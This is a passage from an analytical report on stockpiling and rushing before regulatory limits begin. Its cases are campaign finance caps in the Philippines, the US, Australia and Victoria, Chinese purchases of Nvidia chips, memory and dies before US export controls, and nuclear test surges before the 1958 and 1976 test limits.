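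It is harder to tell from the figures why candidates advertised early. Malou Tiquia, a political strategist, told PCIJ that the three months before the official period were crucial for doing well in the first opinion poll in February. A candidate might therefore have advertised in January even without a limit on later spending. Christian Robert Lim, an election commissioner, did see early advertising as a way to dodge the limits, and wanted candidates' spending to count from the day they file their papers in October. He expected some candidates to respond by starting even earlier, but thought this would be more expensive and harder to sustain. The theory of stockpiling supports his view, since voters would have to remember a September advertisement for eight months.

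### The American 30- and 60-day windows

The United States tried a ban with much shorter windows. For 30 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate and were aimed at that candidate's voters. A union could therefore broadcast an advertisement 61 days before a general election that would have been illegal the next day.

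It is hard to infer a group's motive from the dates of its advertisements. Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion organisation, began broadcasting advertisements on 26 July 2004 that urged people to contact the state's two senators about judicial nominations. One of the senators was running for re-election, so the ban would apply from 15 August, 30 days before the primary. The group went to court for permission to continue during the ban, but it lost at first and kept the advertisements off the air while the ban applied. The lawsuit suggests that the group did not see advertising in July as a good substitute for advertising in September.

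In 2007 the Supreme Court sided with the group and narrowed the ban to advertisements that could reasonably be interpreted only as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. In 2010 it struck down the ban altogether. The original rule therefore applied in full to only two national elections, in 2004 and 2006, too few to separate its effects from those of a close presidential race or an unpopular war.

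Even a clear fall in advertising inside the windows would not show that advertisers had moved it earlier. A union could avoid the restriction without changing an advertisement's date by paying for it through a political action committee (a separate fund made up of voluntary contributions), removing the candidate's name, or sending the message by post. The American reform is therefore weak evidence for or against timing shifts.

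### Early campaigning without a limit to avoid

Much early campaigning probably has little to do with limits. American presidential contenders commonly start more than a year before the election, even though those who decline public funding have had no spending limit since 1976. They start early because it takes time to become known, raise money and recruit volunteers. British parties build voter databases for similar reasons, and the databases are also useful between elections.

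Fixed dates can also lead parties to campaign for longer even when they aren't trying to avoid a limit. Quebec limited election expenses in both 2014 and 2018, but in 2018 everyone knew the date in advance, so parties could book advertising and prepare their campaigns early. However, a party also needs to know the date to spend heavily just before the limit applies, so the increase that Élections Québec found is consistent with both explanations.

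Comparing parties close to their limit with parties far below it would help separate avoidance from ordinary campaigning, as it did with banks near a capital threshold. If avoidance is the main reason for early spending, that spending should be concentrated among those close to the limit. The British and Canadian records fit ordinary campaigning better, because the largest British parties and the largest Canadian third parties had all been spending less than their national limits. The Philippine figures are more suggestive of avoidance, but PCIJ did not compare each candidate's early advertising with that candidate's legal limit.

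Ontario is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Its 2017 rules let third parties advertise freely between twelve and six months before the election period, but its 2021 rules did not. If third parties had been using those months to avoid the limit, their advertising should have fallen sharply after the change, while advertising by political parties, which could still spend freely, should not have. Official returns are of little use for this comparison because groups generally report only spending inside the regulated window. Researchers would need independent monitoring like Nielsen's in the Philippines.

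## Australia's donation caps: fundraising before the start date

On 1 January 2027, Australia will cap donations to federal parties and candidates for the first time. The campaign limits in Britain, Canada and the Philippines apply to spending, whereas this reform also limits what campaigns receive. Money is unusually easy to stockpile because it earns interest in the bank, while leaflets go out of date. Federal fundraisers have therefore had a reason to collect as much as possible in 2026, and some have openly asked donors to give before the caps begin.

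### Yearly caps and a delayed start

The Parliament of Australia passed the reform in February 2025 with the opposition's support. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) administers the limits. According to its *Questions and answers*, a donor may give up to A$50,000 a year to any one recipient and up to A$1.6 million a year in total. A national party may spend up to A$90 million a year on federal campaigning, with no more than A$800,000 aimed at any one lower-house seat. An independent standing for a lower-house seat has the same A$800,000 limit.

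All these caps apply per calendar year and stay the same in an election year. The next election is due by May 2028, so a donor could give a candidate A$50,000 in December 2027 and another A$50,000 a few weeks later. A party could spend A$90 million in 2027 and up to A$90 million more in the months before the vote. Someone who wants to give one candidate A$300,000 for that election can give all of it by 31 December 2026, but at most A$100,000 after that.

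The caps were due to start on 1 July 2026, according to the AEC's *Changes to electoral laws* (2025), but on 31 March 2026 the government announced a six-month delay. AEC (2026) had recommended the delay because a by-election in the seat of Farrer on 9 May clashed with critical tests of the new reporting system. The commission's election software is old, and changing it during a by-election could have put the vote at risk. Don Farrell, the minister responsible for electoral law, said he had accepted the commissioner's "comprehensive and trusted advice", according to AAP's *Political donation disclosure reforms delayed by months*.

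Graeme Orr, an emeritus professor at the University of Queensland, suspects that the major parties also wanted time to catch up with One Nation, a populist anti-immigration party that had received some very large gifts in the first half of the year. The Queenslander's *One Nation funding linked to delay in electoral reforms* (2026) reports that sources in those parties scoffed at this, saying that a longer wait would not change who received donations. Orr's explanation rests on the timing alone, while the AEC's is specific and fits the dates. But the parties' reply is also weak, because extra time helps any party with rich supporters who have not yet given. Whatever the reason for the delay, donors had 22 months' notice.

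### Gifts, accounts and investments at the changeover

The AEC's *Transitional Rules for funding and disclosure* apply the caps to gifts made on or after 1 January 2027, so a donation of any size made on 31 December 2026 does not count toward the donor's 2027 cap.

The rules also exempt a "transition time gift", which is a gift made to a candidate after the caps begin, for an election or by-election formally called before then. If the government called a by-election in late December for a vote in January, a supporter could give a candidate A$80,000 on 10 January without breaching the cap. The exemption keeps the rules from changing for candidates mid-campaign, and it matters only if an election is under way at New Year, when the caps begin.

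Spending counts toward the spending cap if a party incurs it on or after 1 January. The gift cap therefore doesn't apply to stockpiled cash, but the spending cap does, which limits how large a stockpile is useful. An independent who has saved A$3 million still can't spend more than A$800,000 a year. Goods and services bought before the start date may be treated differently. On the AEC's wording, a party that commissions and pays for voter research in December 2026 would seem to keep the cost outside the cap even if it uses the research in 2028. The cost would count under British law, which goes by the date of use.

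From January, parties and candidates must put all gifts for federal campaigning into a "federal account" and pay all their electoral expenses from one. A federal account is held at an Australian bank or similar institution and contains only money for federal purposes. Parties and candidates can use an existing account and carry its balance from one year to the next, so the requirement does not stop them from saving money, though it helps the AEC track it.

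Under the 2025 law, interest on a federal account stays in the account and can pay for campaigning. A managed investment fund is unlikely to qualify as an account, so parties probably could not have put new federal donations into one. But the AEC says parties may pay dividends or sale proceeds into a federal account if they come from investments held before 1 January 2026. It may have meant 2027, when the scheme starts.

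The government then loosened the restriction on investing. It introduced an amending bill on 17 November 2026, and the AEC confirms that Parliament passed it on 25 November. According to EconoTimes' *Australia's Election-Finance Fight Centers on Party Investment Funds* (2026), the Guardian reported that the bill would let holders of federal accounts invest money they didn't yet need and would exclude the returns from the donation limits. That report describes the bill before the final vote, so the details may have changed. Farrell said the bill gave campaigners more choice in how they managed their money.

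Everyone with a federal account could invest, but those who already have more money would earn more. At a return of 5%, a party with A$50 million invested would earn A$2.5 million a year, the same amount as 50 donors giving the maximum. A new candidate with A$100,000 would earn A$5,000. David Pocock, an independent senator, warned that uncapped money could flow from the major parties' investment vehicles into their political accounts.

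### The fundraising drives of 2026

Climate 200, a group that funds independent candidates, launched an emergency appeal on 11 November, seven weeks before the caps begin. Within a fortnight, 750 donors had given it more than A$500,000. The Sydney Morning Herald and Brisbane Times reported these figures under a headline that described the group as stockpiling. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, summarised their story in *Climate 200 raises over $500,000 from 750 donors before new donation caps*.

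The average gift was about A$670, and someone who gives that much could legally give it again in January. The cap matters more to Climate 200 when it passes the money on. In 2025 it spent A$10.86 million supporting 35 candidates, or about A$310,000 each, according to HeadTopics' *Climate 200 launches emergency fundraising blitz before new donation caps take effect*. From January it can give each candidate only A$50,000 a year, and all of them together A$1.6 million. It may also spend A$100,000 a year of its own in each seat. If it backed 35 candidates again, it could give and spend a total of about A$5.1 million a year, or A$10.2 million over 2027 and 2028. That is close to the 2025 total, but it would have to use half of the money in 2027, when voters may not be paying attention. Climate 200 would therefore gain most by transferring money to candidates before the caps start in January.

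Hannah Ferguson, a media entrepreneur raising money to run as an independent, is offering friendship bracelets to her first 500 donors, and a backer has promised to match their donations. After 1 January, the backer could match only up to A$50,000 a year.

One Nation raised most of its publicly reported money earlier in the year. *As Trump-adjacent populism surges in Australia, wealthy donors join in* (Reuters, 2026) described several of the gifts. The party's previous record gift from an individual was A$100,000. In June, *Gina Rinehart-hosted fundraiser for Pauline Hanson eclipses rival Liberal Party dinner* (Glasgow, 2026) reported on a dinner held for the party's leader by Rinehart, a mining billionaire and Australia's richest person. The party was also running a public appeal, which it said had raised more than A$3 million from almost 50,000 donors by 12 June (*‘Smokescreen’: Labor hits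 out at One Nation fundraising*, Michael West Media, 2026). By 16 June the total had passed A$4 million (*Donations to ‘gobsmacked’ One Nation top $4m*, The New Daily, 2026). Labor politicians doubted the figures.

| One Nation's reported income, 2026 | Amount | Size of each gift compared with the A$50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft from Rinehart, April | About A$1.5 million | 30 times |
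| Angus Aitken, stockbroker, pledged by May | A$1.1 million | 22 times |
| Two employees of Rinehart's company, by May | A$500,000 each | 10 times |
| Dinner in Perth, 11 June | More than 50 guests at A$15,000 | Under a third |
| Public appeal, to 12 June | More than A$3 million | About A$60 per donor |

The aircraft is a good example of a stockpiled asset, because One Nation received it before the caps began and could still be flying it during the 2028 campaign. But the gifts are poor evidence of a rush to beat the deadline. The donors who spoke to Reuters talked about red tape, frustration with the conservative parties and a terrorist attack in Sydney, and did not mention the caps. One Nation had also climbed to second place in national polls, which would have attracted money under any rules. That makes it hard to tell how much the deadline contributed, a problem that also arises in the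 1992 case, where share prices rose before executives cashed in their options.

The least is known about fundraising by the largest parties. HeadTopics reports that Labor and the conservative Coalition parties have been fundraising aggressively since the government announced the delay, and that One Nation has joined them, but it gives no totals. Byron Fay, who runs Climate 200, says the deadline has set off a scramble for money across politics, though Fay was asking for donations at the time.

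The AEC will publish disclosure returns for the year to 30 June 2026 by 1 February 2027, which should show the large gifts to One Nation. Returns for July to December 2026 are due on 11 March, and the AEC will publish them by 22 April. The size of the late rush won't be known until then. Donors don't have to file a return for that half-year unless they give more than A$17,300, so most of Climate 200's supporters will probably remain anonymous.

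Even complete returns will be hard to interpret. Large gifts will stop in January because the law will forbid them, so the drop won't show whether donors merely gave earlier. A better test would compare gifts above A$50,000 with gifts between A$17,300 and A$50,000. If donors were rushing to beat the cap, the larger gifts should have grown much faster than the smaller ones in late 2026.

### The dispute over who benefits

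Farrell has defended the law as a way to reduce the cost of elections so that ordinary people can win seats without billionaires' backing. "There are no secret loopholes in this legislation," Farrell told reporters when it passed, according to SBS's *Cross bench furious about bill limiting campaign spending*. The gift cap would have stopped the largest donations to One Nation, which was not among the parties that agreed to the reform.

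The independents object mainly to how the caps apply to parties. According to Climate 200, a party with several state branches can collect up to A$450,000 a year from one donor, nine times as much as an independent can. The AEC says whether each branch has its own A$50,000 limit depends on how the party is organised.

They also complain about public funding, which the law increases. In The Point's *Changes to Australian election laws have a major party skew* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, cites government court documents on what would have happened if the new rules had applied in 2025. Labor would have received an extra A$18 million from taxpayers and the Liberals A$14 million, more than they would have lost in donations. Three independents would have been between A$447,000 and A$746,000 worse off. These figures are more credible than Climate 200's own estimates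 because they come from the government, which is defending the law.

Two former independent members of parliament, Zoe Daniel and Rex Patrick, have challenged the law in the High Court, which will not hear the case until after the caps begin. Campaigners must therefore plan for limits the court may later strike down. GetUp, a progressive campaign group, shares some of the independents' objections but has warned against giving up on donation limits.

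### Victoria's exempt party funds

The state of Victoria has already lost a similar case. In 2018 it capped donations at A$4,000 per donor over each four-year election period. A registered party could appoint a "nominated entity", an organisation that held assets for it, and the cap did not apply to payments from that entity to the party. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the state justified this exemption by saying that some parties already kept their property and investments in such bodies.

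An entity appointed before 1 July 2020 had to operate for the "principal benefit" of the party's members, while one appointed later had to meet the stricter test of operating for their "sole benefit". Only the three major parties had appointed entities before 1 July 2020, and all three had substantial assets.

Suppose an old party's entity owns A$20 million in shares and property that return 4% a year. It can pay the party A$800,000 a year, or A$3.2 million over the election period, without spending the capital. A new party would need 800 donors giving the full A$4,000 to match that total. Even if it could appoint its own entity, it would have no assets to put in it. The cap also makes the old party's assets more valuable, because it prevents a new party from catching up with a few large gifts.

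An independent candidate and the founder of a new party challenged the law in *Hopper v Victoria*. On 15 April 2026 the High Court unanimously ruled in their favour. It accepted that reducing corruption and undue influence was a legitimate aim, but found that the cap and the exemption together placed an unequal burden on political communication, which the Australian constitution implicitly protects. Victoria conceded that it could not justify the difference between entities appointed before and after the cut-off. Because Parliament had designed the rules as a package, the court struck down the whole part of the Act that contained them. The ruling left Victoria without donation caps, disclosure rules or a ban on foreign donations seven months before a state election.

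The government had tried to fix part of the problem in December 2025, when it introduced a bill to let independents appoint nominated entities and to make it easier for minor parties to do so. According to Lily D'Ambrosio's *Making Campaigns Fairer And More Transparent*, the bill would also have capped transfers and restricted them to administrative costs. Equal access to nominated entities would still have done little for a candidate with no assets.

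After the ruling, Victoria passed a replacement law in June 2026 and backdated it to 15 April. The law caps donations at A$7,500 over four years, with a lower limit of A$5,030 until the November election. New parties and first-time independents may accept twice as much. Someone who gave a party A$100,000 on 1 May, when no cap existed, was entitled to get almost all of it back by 9 July. Victoria's donors therefore had much less to gain from rushing than federal donors did, because the federal government announced its start date in advance and exempted earlier gifts.

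The law also ended the exemption for nominated entities. By 28 November, parties had to repay any transfers above the general cap that they had received from these entities since November 2018 and still held in their old state campaign accounts. They did not have to repay money they had already spent on campaigning.

Lily D'Ambrosio's *Keeping Big Money Out Of Elections* presented the new law as a way to stop the people with "the deepest pockets" from deciding elections. The Parliament of Victoria's *Electoral laws reinstate donation caps* (2026) reports that the opposition worried the government was using the emergency to entrench its position. According to a law firm's article, someone may challenge this law too, because some of the public funding goes only to parties that already have elected members.

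The federal scheme also has nominated entities. Their spending counts towards the party's A$90 million cap, but money passed between an entity and its party is not a gift, so the A$50,000 cap does not apply. *Hopper* doesn't settle whether this exemption is lawful, because Victoria's concession meant that the court did not have to decide how far a legislature may protect wealth that parties built up before a cap. The judges may have to decide that when they hear Daniel and Patrick's case.

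## Case histories: AI chips before export controls and nuclear tests before test limits

A case history examines one rush closely instead of comparing many buyers. It can draw on orders, memos and memoirs to establish that a rush took place and, sometimes, what people hoped to gain by acting early. It is less reliable than a statistical study for measuring the size of the rush, and it can't show how common rushes are.

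Since 2023, US controls on sales of AI hardware to China have set off several rushes to buy it. During the Cold War, governments similarly hurried to learn what they could from nuclear tests before limits on testing applied.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The United States first restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits, including the A800 and the H800. According to IFP, an American think tank, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before a second rule stopped its sale to China.

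The government announced that second rule in mid-October 2023 and gave 30 days' notice. Fortune (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024, and that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of them before the deadline. On 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the government had brought the rule into force at once, which cut the notice period to about a week. The $5 billion was the value of orders for the following year, not the size of a stockpile. The rush was Nvidia's attempt to ship some of those orders early.

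Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slower still. During 2024 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for possible US restrictions on it too, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried in KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. The rush orders were worth more than $12 billion, and Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth by the time the US government began requiring export licences in April. At about $12,000 a chip, each billion dollars bought some 83,000 chips, or one month's supply, so the companies got several months' supply instead of the year's worth they wanted.

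MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025) gives a larger total because it covers more buyers. It cites The Information's figure of at least $16 billion in H20 orders from Chinese companies in the first three months of 2025. Those orders nearly equalled Nvidia's China sales for the whole year to January 2025, which were $17.1 billion according to GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Place $16B in Nvidia AI Chip Orders*.

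Some of that jump would probably have happened anyway. Nvidia had just fitted the H20 with better memory, and Chinese developers were already short of chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them, DeepSeek, ran its R1 model slowly for users in order to save computing capacity. Buyers who expect a shortage may also order more than they need in the hope of getting a larger share, so deliveries are a better guide than orders to how much anyone stockpiled. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

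The companies had feared a rule for months but never had a date to plan around. Reports earlier that week had even claimed the administration would leave the H20 alone, according to Data Center Dynamics. Investors were also surprised, and Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). The $5.5 billion is the charge Nvidia expected to take, mostly for H20 chips it had made or committed to buy and could no longer sell. Because the rule came suddenly, Nvidia was left with much of the inventory.

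The policy changed before anyone found out how long the delivered chips would have lasted. In July 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all, according to S&P Global. In January 2026 it began considering applications to export the more powerful H200, within a ceiling tied to American sales, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026). A company that had stockpiled H20s would have been holding an inferior chip as a better one became available.

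### Memory bought before December 2024

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. China could make very little of it in 2024 and bought most of what it used from South Korea. According to a Reuters report carried that August by Taipei Times (2024), Huawei, Baidu and start-ups had been buying more from Samsung since early in the year because they expected US controls. One source put China's share of Samsung's revenue from this memory at about 30% in the first half of 2024. Most of the buyers wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best, according to Asia Times.

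The 30% share is weaker evidence of stockpiling than it looks. Samsung had failed to become a supplier for Western AI chips, according to Patel and colleagues, so China would have made up a large part of its sales anyway.

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on high-bandwidth memory and gave companies until 31 December to comply fully. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly over the whole period. Other suppliers and routes brought China's total to 13 million. They blame the government and the press for signalling the controls many months ahead. But they also describe the surge as a whole quarter's exports, so some of the 7 million stacks may have left South Korea before the announcement.

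Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its main product in 2025, the Ascend 910C, used eight stacks of memory. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 of these chips, slightly more than the roughly 800,000 AI chips of all types that Huawei produced in 2025. One month's notice therefore let Huawei stockpile enough memory for about a year of production. Huawei's internal assessment was similar. It expected its stored memory to last a full year, according to TrendForce, which cites a report by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

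In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese firms to run out of foreign memory by the end of the year, but their figures suggest it could last longer. The 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, while Huawei made only about 1.3 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025 combined, many of them a smaller model. Other Chinese firms also used some of the memory, but Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei still had enough for several hundred thousand more chips that year.

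By then the stock was losing value. Most of the leftover memory was the older HBM2E, which doesn't suit the Ascend 950DT, a chip Huawei planned to start making in late 2026. Huawei could still use the memory, but probably only to make more of the previous year's 910C.

Memory also reached China illegally after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which intermediaries attached memory to chips that didn't work and exported the package. They believe this trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it. It is hard to tell afterwards which memory was smuggled and which was stockpiled lawfully by companies that took delivery before 31 December. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei could make 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026 combines stockpiled memory with memory smuggled in during 2025.

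### Processor dies and chip-making machines

The processor in an AI chip is made of one or more dies, which are individual pieces of silicon. US rules already barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced dies, from supplying Huawei, but Huawei got them through shell companies. IFP puts the number at more than 2 million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million.

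Huawei was therefore evading an existing control, not buying ahead of a new one, but it used the dies like a stockpile. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at 653,000 910Cs and about 150,000 910Bs, which would have needed roughly 1.5 million dies. At that rate, the 2.9 million dies from TSMC would last about two years. Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by mid-2026. They also expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to be able to make enough dies by the end of 2025, so the TSMC dies would have lasted until a domestic supplier was ready. The replacement wasn't as good, though. According to Epoch AI, Huawei made the dies in its next chip about 40% smaller, probably because large dies made by SMIC contain too many defects.

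Chipmaking machines are a different kind of stock because each one can produce chips for years. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch manufacturers from its equipment controls and leaves their governments to adopt matching rules. Patel and colleagues say those governments often do so six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese manufacturers charge extra for quick delivery. Many important suppliers now earn well over 40% of their revenue in China. CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it. The United States had still not done so by September 2025.

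Much of this buying was ordinary growth. Huawei's spending on chip-making equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, while it was building factories. CXMT was also expanding, and expected to raise its output from about 250,000 wafers a month to 300,000 by the end of 2025. It would take a count of the uninstalled machines to know how much of the equipment was a reserve.

| What Chinese firms acquired | Rule they expected | Notice | Quantity | How long it lasted |
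|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 and similar chips, 2023 | Ban on sales | 30 days announced, about a week in practice | Over $5 billion ordered for 2024, early deliveries unknown | Unknown |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2024 | Ban on sales | Months of press reports, then 29 days | 13 million stacks | Into 2026 |
| H20 chips, 2025 | Ban or licence requirement | Fears since 2024, but no date | About a million sought, several months' supply delivered | Not tested, as the US reversed the rule within months |
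| TSMC dies | None, because a ban already applied | None | 2 to 2.9 million | Forecast to run out by mid-2026 |
| Chip-making machines | Japanese and Dutch controls matching US ones | About six months | Years' worth of equipment | Years, if owners can maintain them |

### Whether the controls lost their effect

IFP argues that the United States has been too slow to update its export controls, and that Chinese firms have used the delays to collect large numbers of chips and components. Others counter that the controls take hold once these stocks run down or age.

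Patel and colleagues complain bitterly about the month in which Samsung sold off its memory stock, but they also conclude that export controls have held back Chinese chip production. They forecast that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough memory, but could make at most about 300,000 with only Chinese-made memory.

Huawei has done better than that forecast. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Half are the 950PR, which probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. Huawei intends this chip for processing users' prompts, where memory speed matters less than it does when the model writes its answer. Another 430,000 chips use memory from old stock or smuggled in 2025. Of the rest, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 use other smuggled memory.

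Together, these chips will provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships in 2026. Epoch AI expects the figure to stay at around 1% until 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This strongly supports the view that the memory controls eventually worked, although some of the gap comes from Huawei's weaker processors, which result from earlier controls on chip-making machines.

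The month's notice therefore seems to have delayed the memory shortage by about a year without preventing it. How much the delay matters depends on whether domestic production can replace the stockpile before it runs out. Domestic production of dies nearly did, but one extra year was far too short for memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply to be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and still 11 times as large in 2028. People who think a year's progress in AI could be decisive will still regard the notice as a serious mistake, and the production figures can't settle whether they are right.

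Huawei's output also doesn't fully measure what Chinese developers can do. They can rent foreign chips in other countries, and ByteDance trained its Seed models in the United States on an American company's cloud, according to Patel and colleagues. Developers that can rent chips abroad have less need to stockpile them and suffer less from a shortage in China.

### Nuclear tests before the moratorium of 1958

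The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, and neither resumed until the late summer of 1961. Both had tested far more than usual in the months before they stopped. The American figures in the table come from *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran, 1994), and the Soviet figures come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is that of a thousand tons.

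| Year | US tests | Total US yield (megatons) | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 20.8 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 35.6 | 34 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 23 | 0.8 | 21 |
| 1975 | 22 | 4.0 | 19 |
| 1976 | 21 | 4.5 | 21 |
| 1977 | 20 | 0.5 | 24 |

The total yield of American nuclear tests was about 70% higher in 1958 than in 1956, but still below the 48 megatons of 1954. Comparing 1958 with 1957 is misleading, because it shows a hundredfold rise that mostly reflects the testing schedule. The United States exploded its largest bombs at Pacific atolls, and in the mid-1950s it did so every other year, including 1956 but not 1957. The number of tests is better evidence of a rush, because it was more than four times the 1956 figure and more than twice that of 1957.

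On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, four days after the last explosion at Enewetak, one of the two main Pacific sites. The largest American tests therefore came before the offer, though the American and Soviet governments had already been discussing a halt. Smaller tests in Nevada continued until the end of October.

Soviet testing more than doubled too. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*, count 24 atmospheric tests at that Arctic site in 1958, totaling 16.2 megatons, up from two tests totaling 4.5 megatons in 1957. But the Soviet Union had only started atmospheric tests there in September 1957, so an increase was likely regardless of diplomacy.

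One detail does suggest haste. Khalturin and colleagues list only two failures among the 85 atmospheric tests the Soviet Union held at Novaya Zemlya between 1957 and 1962, and both happened days before the moratorium, on 19 and 25 October 1958. One would expect devices that weren't quite ready to be tested at that point, though two failures could easily be a coincidence.

### High-yield tests before March 1976

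The second surge is much better documented. On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The limit was due to start on 31 March 1976, according to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976), so both governments could still hold larger tests for almost 21 months.

American officials had asked for the delay so that they could finish high-yield tests before the ban began. In June 1974, before the signing, Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, told the agencies concerned that the ban should begin no earlier than January 1976. He also passed on Nixon's instruction to draw up a programme that would finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons by then. Ernest Graves, an army general closely involved in the negotiations, later recalled that his side had insisted on 18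 months' grace to complete weapons programmes that needed high-yield tests, and had won extra money for them. In November 1974 the tests scheduled before the deadline received the highest national priority for supplies, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 280* (1974).

The number of American tests hardly changed, but their total yield rose fivefold between 1974 and 1975 and stayed high in 1976. Most of the 1976 total must have come in the first three months, before the limit applied. In 1977 the average test was about 24 kilotons, down from 184 in 1975. The government had moved its large tests to earlier dates and had not rescheduled most of the small ones, as one would expect when a limit applies to the size of each test rather than the number of tests.

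These yields are estimates, because the government usually published only a range for each test. Norris and Cochran counted any test between 200 and 1,000 kilotons as 300 until February 1976. The government published narrower ranges for March 1976, so they counted the larger tests as 750 kilotons. The rise from 1975 to 1976 may be an artefact of this change, but the change can't explain the rise from 1974 to 1975, because they treated both years the same way.

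Even so, someone who had only the yields might not recognise a rush. American tests had a total yield of 3.1 megatons in 1970 and 4.9 in 1971, so the figures for 1975 and 1976 look like a return to normal after three quiet years. Kissinger's memorandum and Graves's recollections show that the deadline was the reason for the increase.

There are no equivalent Soviet documents, and the Soviet figures show no obvious surge after the signing. The two largest Soviet underground tests, of about 4.2 and 3.5 megatons, took place in September and October 1973, months before the negotiations. According to Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, the total yield of Soviet tests fell from 21.2 megatons in 1971–75 to 4.8 megatons in 1976–80, although the number of tests rose from 104 to 131. That shows the limit changed what the Soviet Union tested, but five-year totals can't show whether it hurried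 its tests in the 21 months before the limit took effect.

In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, gave a possible reason for the lack of a rush. He wrote that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for very large tests. This fits the Soviet record better than the American one, since the American government would hardly have given its tests top priority if it had nothing left to test. It doesn't fully explain the Soviet record either, because Timerbaev also recalled that the Soviet military and weapons ministry had wanted permission for a few explosions above the limit, including one or two of over a megaton, which the Americans refused to discuss.

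The negotiators did prevent governments from evading the limit by reclassifying weapons tests as peaceful explosions. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as creating underground gas stores, and the 1974 treaty did not cover them. A second treaty in 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each of these explosions. Timerbaev admitted that nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, so the treaties treated any explosion at a test site as a test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. A government could still have disguised a test, but it could not have tested a larger bomb that way because the limit was the same for both.

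American officials tried to repeat the arrangement in 1977, when President Carter's administration was considering a ban on all nuclear tests. According to a chronology by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1980), the military chiefs opposed the ban, but wanted any start date to leave time to finish testing for key weapons. The people who ran the American nuclear programme could arrange a start date that suited them because they were inside the government that negotiated the treaty, whereas Chinese chip buyers had to guess when Washington would impose export controls.

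### Designs that last and skills that fade

Huawei can use each memory stack in only one chip, whereas a government that has proved a warhead design can build any number of copies, even decades later, without another test. The owner of a trained AI model can copy it just as freely, though the model goes out of date much sooner than a warhead design.

The ability to produce new designs is less durable than a stockpile. Under Carter, a working group of the National Security Council's Special Coordination Committee reviewed the end of the 1958 moratorium. The Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing and began an intensive, well-planned series. The United States tested a weapon from its existing stockpile within a few weeks, but its development programme had declined during the three-year moratorium, and it needed well over a year to hold a significant test of anything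 new. The group was advising on another test ban, and American weapons officials had an interest in stressing the danger of such a decline.

Another rush preceded the ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the three nuclear powers involved signed in August 1963. The United States held 98 tests in 1962, its highest annual total, which Norris and Cochran attribute to the expected ban. But it was also responding to the Soviet test series and working through three years of postponed tests, so the coming treaty is unlikely to be the only cause. The treaty's effect is clearer in the Soviet case. Khalturin and colleagues report that during the negotiations, Soviet managers halted most work on tunnels for underground tests at Novaya Zemlya and put almost all the site's resources into atmospheric explosions, which the treaty would soon prohibit. They resumed tunnelling in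 August 1963.

The Soviet Union had also used the moratorium to prepare for further tests, since it banned explosions but not construction. Between November 1958 and August 1961 it built a large new area at Novaya Zemlya for atmospheric tests of up to about 100 megatons, and in October 1961 it exploded the most powerful bomb in history there, with a yield of 50 to 58 megatons. A cap on training AI models that did not limit data centre construction would give developers the same opportunity to prepare.

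## How AI compute rules and proposals measure time

Most compute thresholds enacted by governments count the computation used to train one model, and the count never resets, so a developer can't get below the threshold by training in December instead of January. Fixed time windows, which do create opportunities to gain from timing, appear mainly in company-size tests, chip export quotas and proposed caps.

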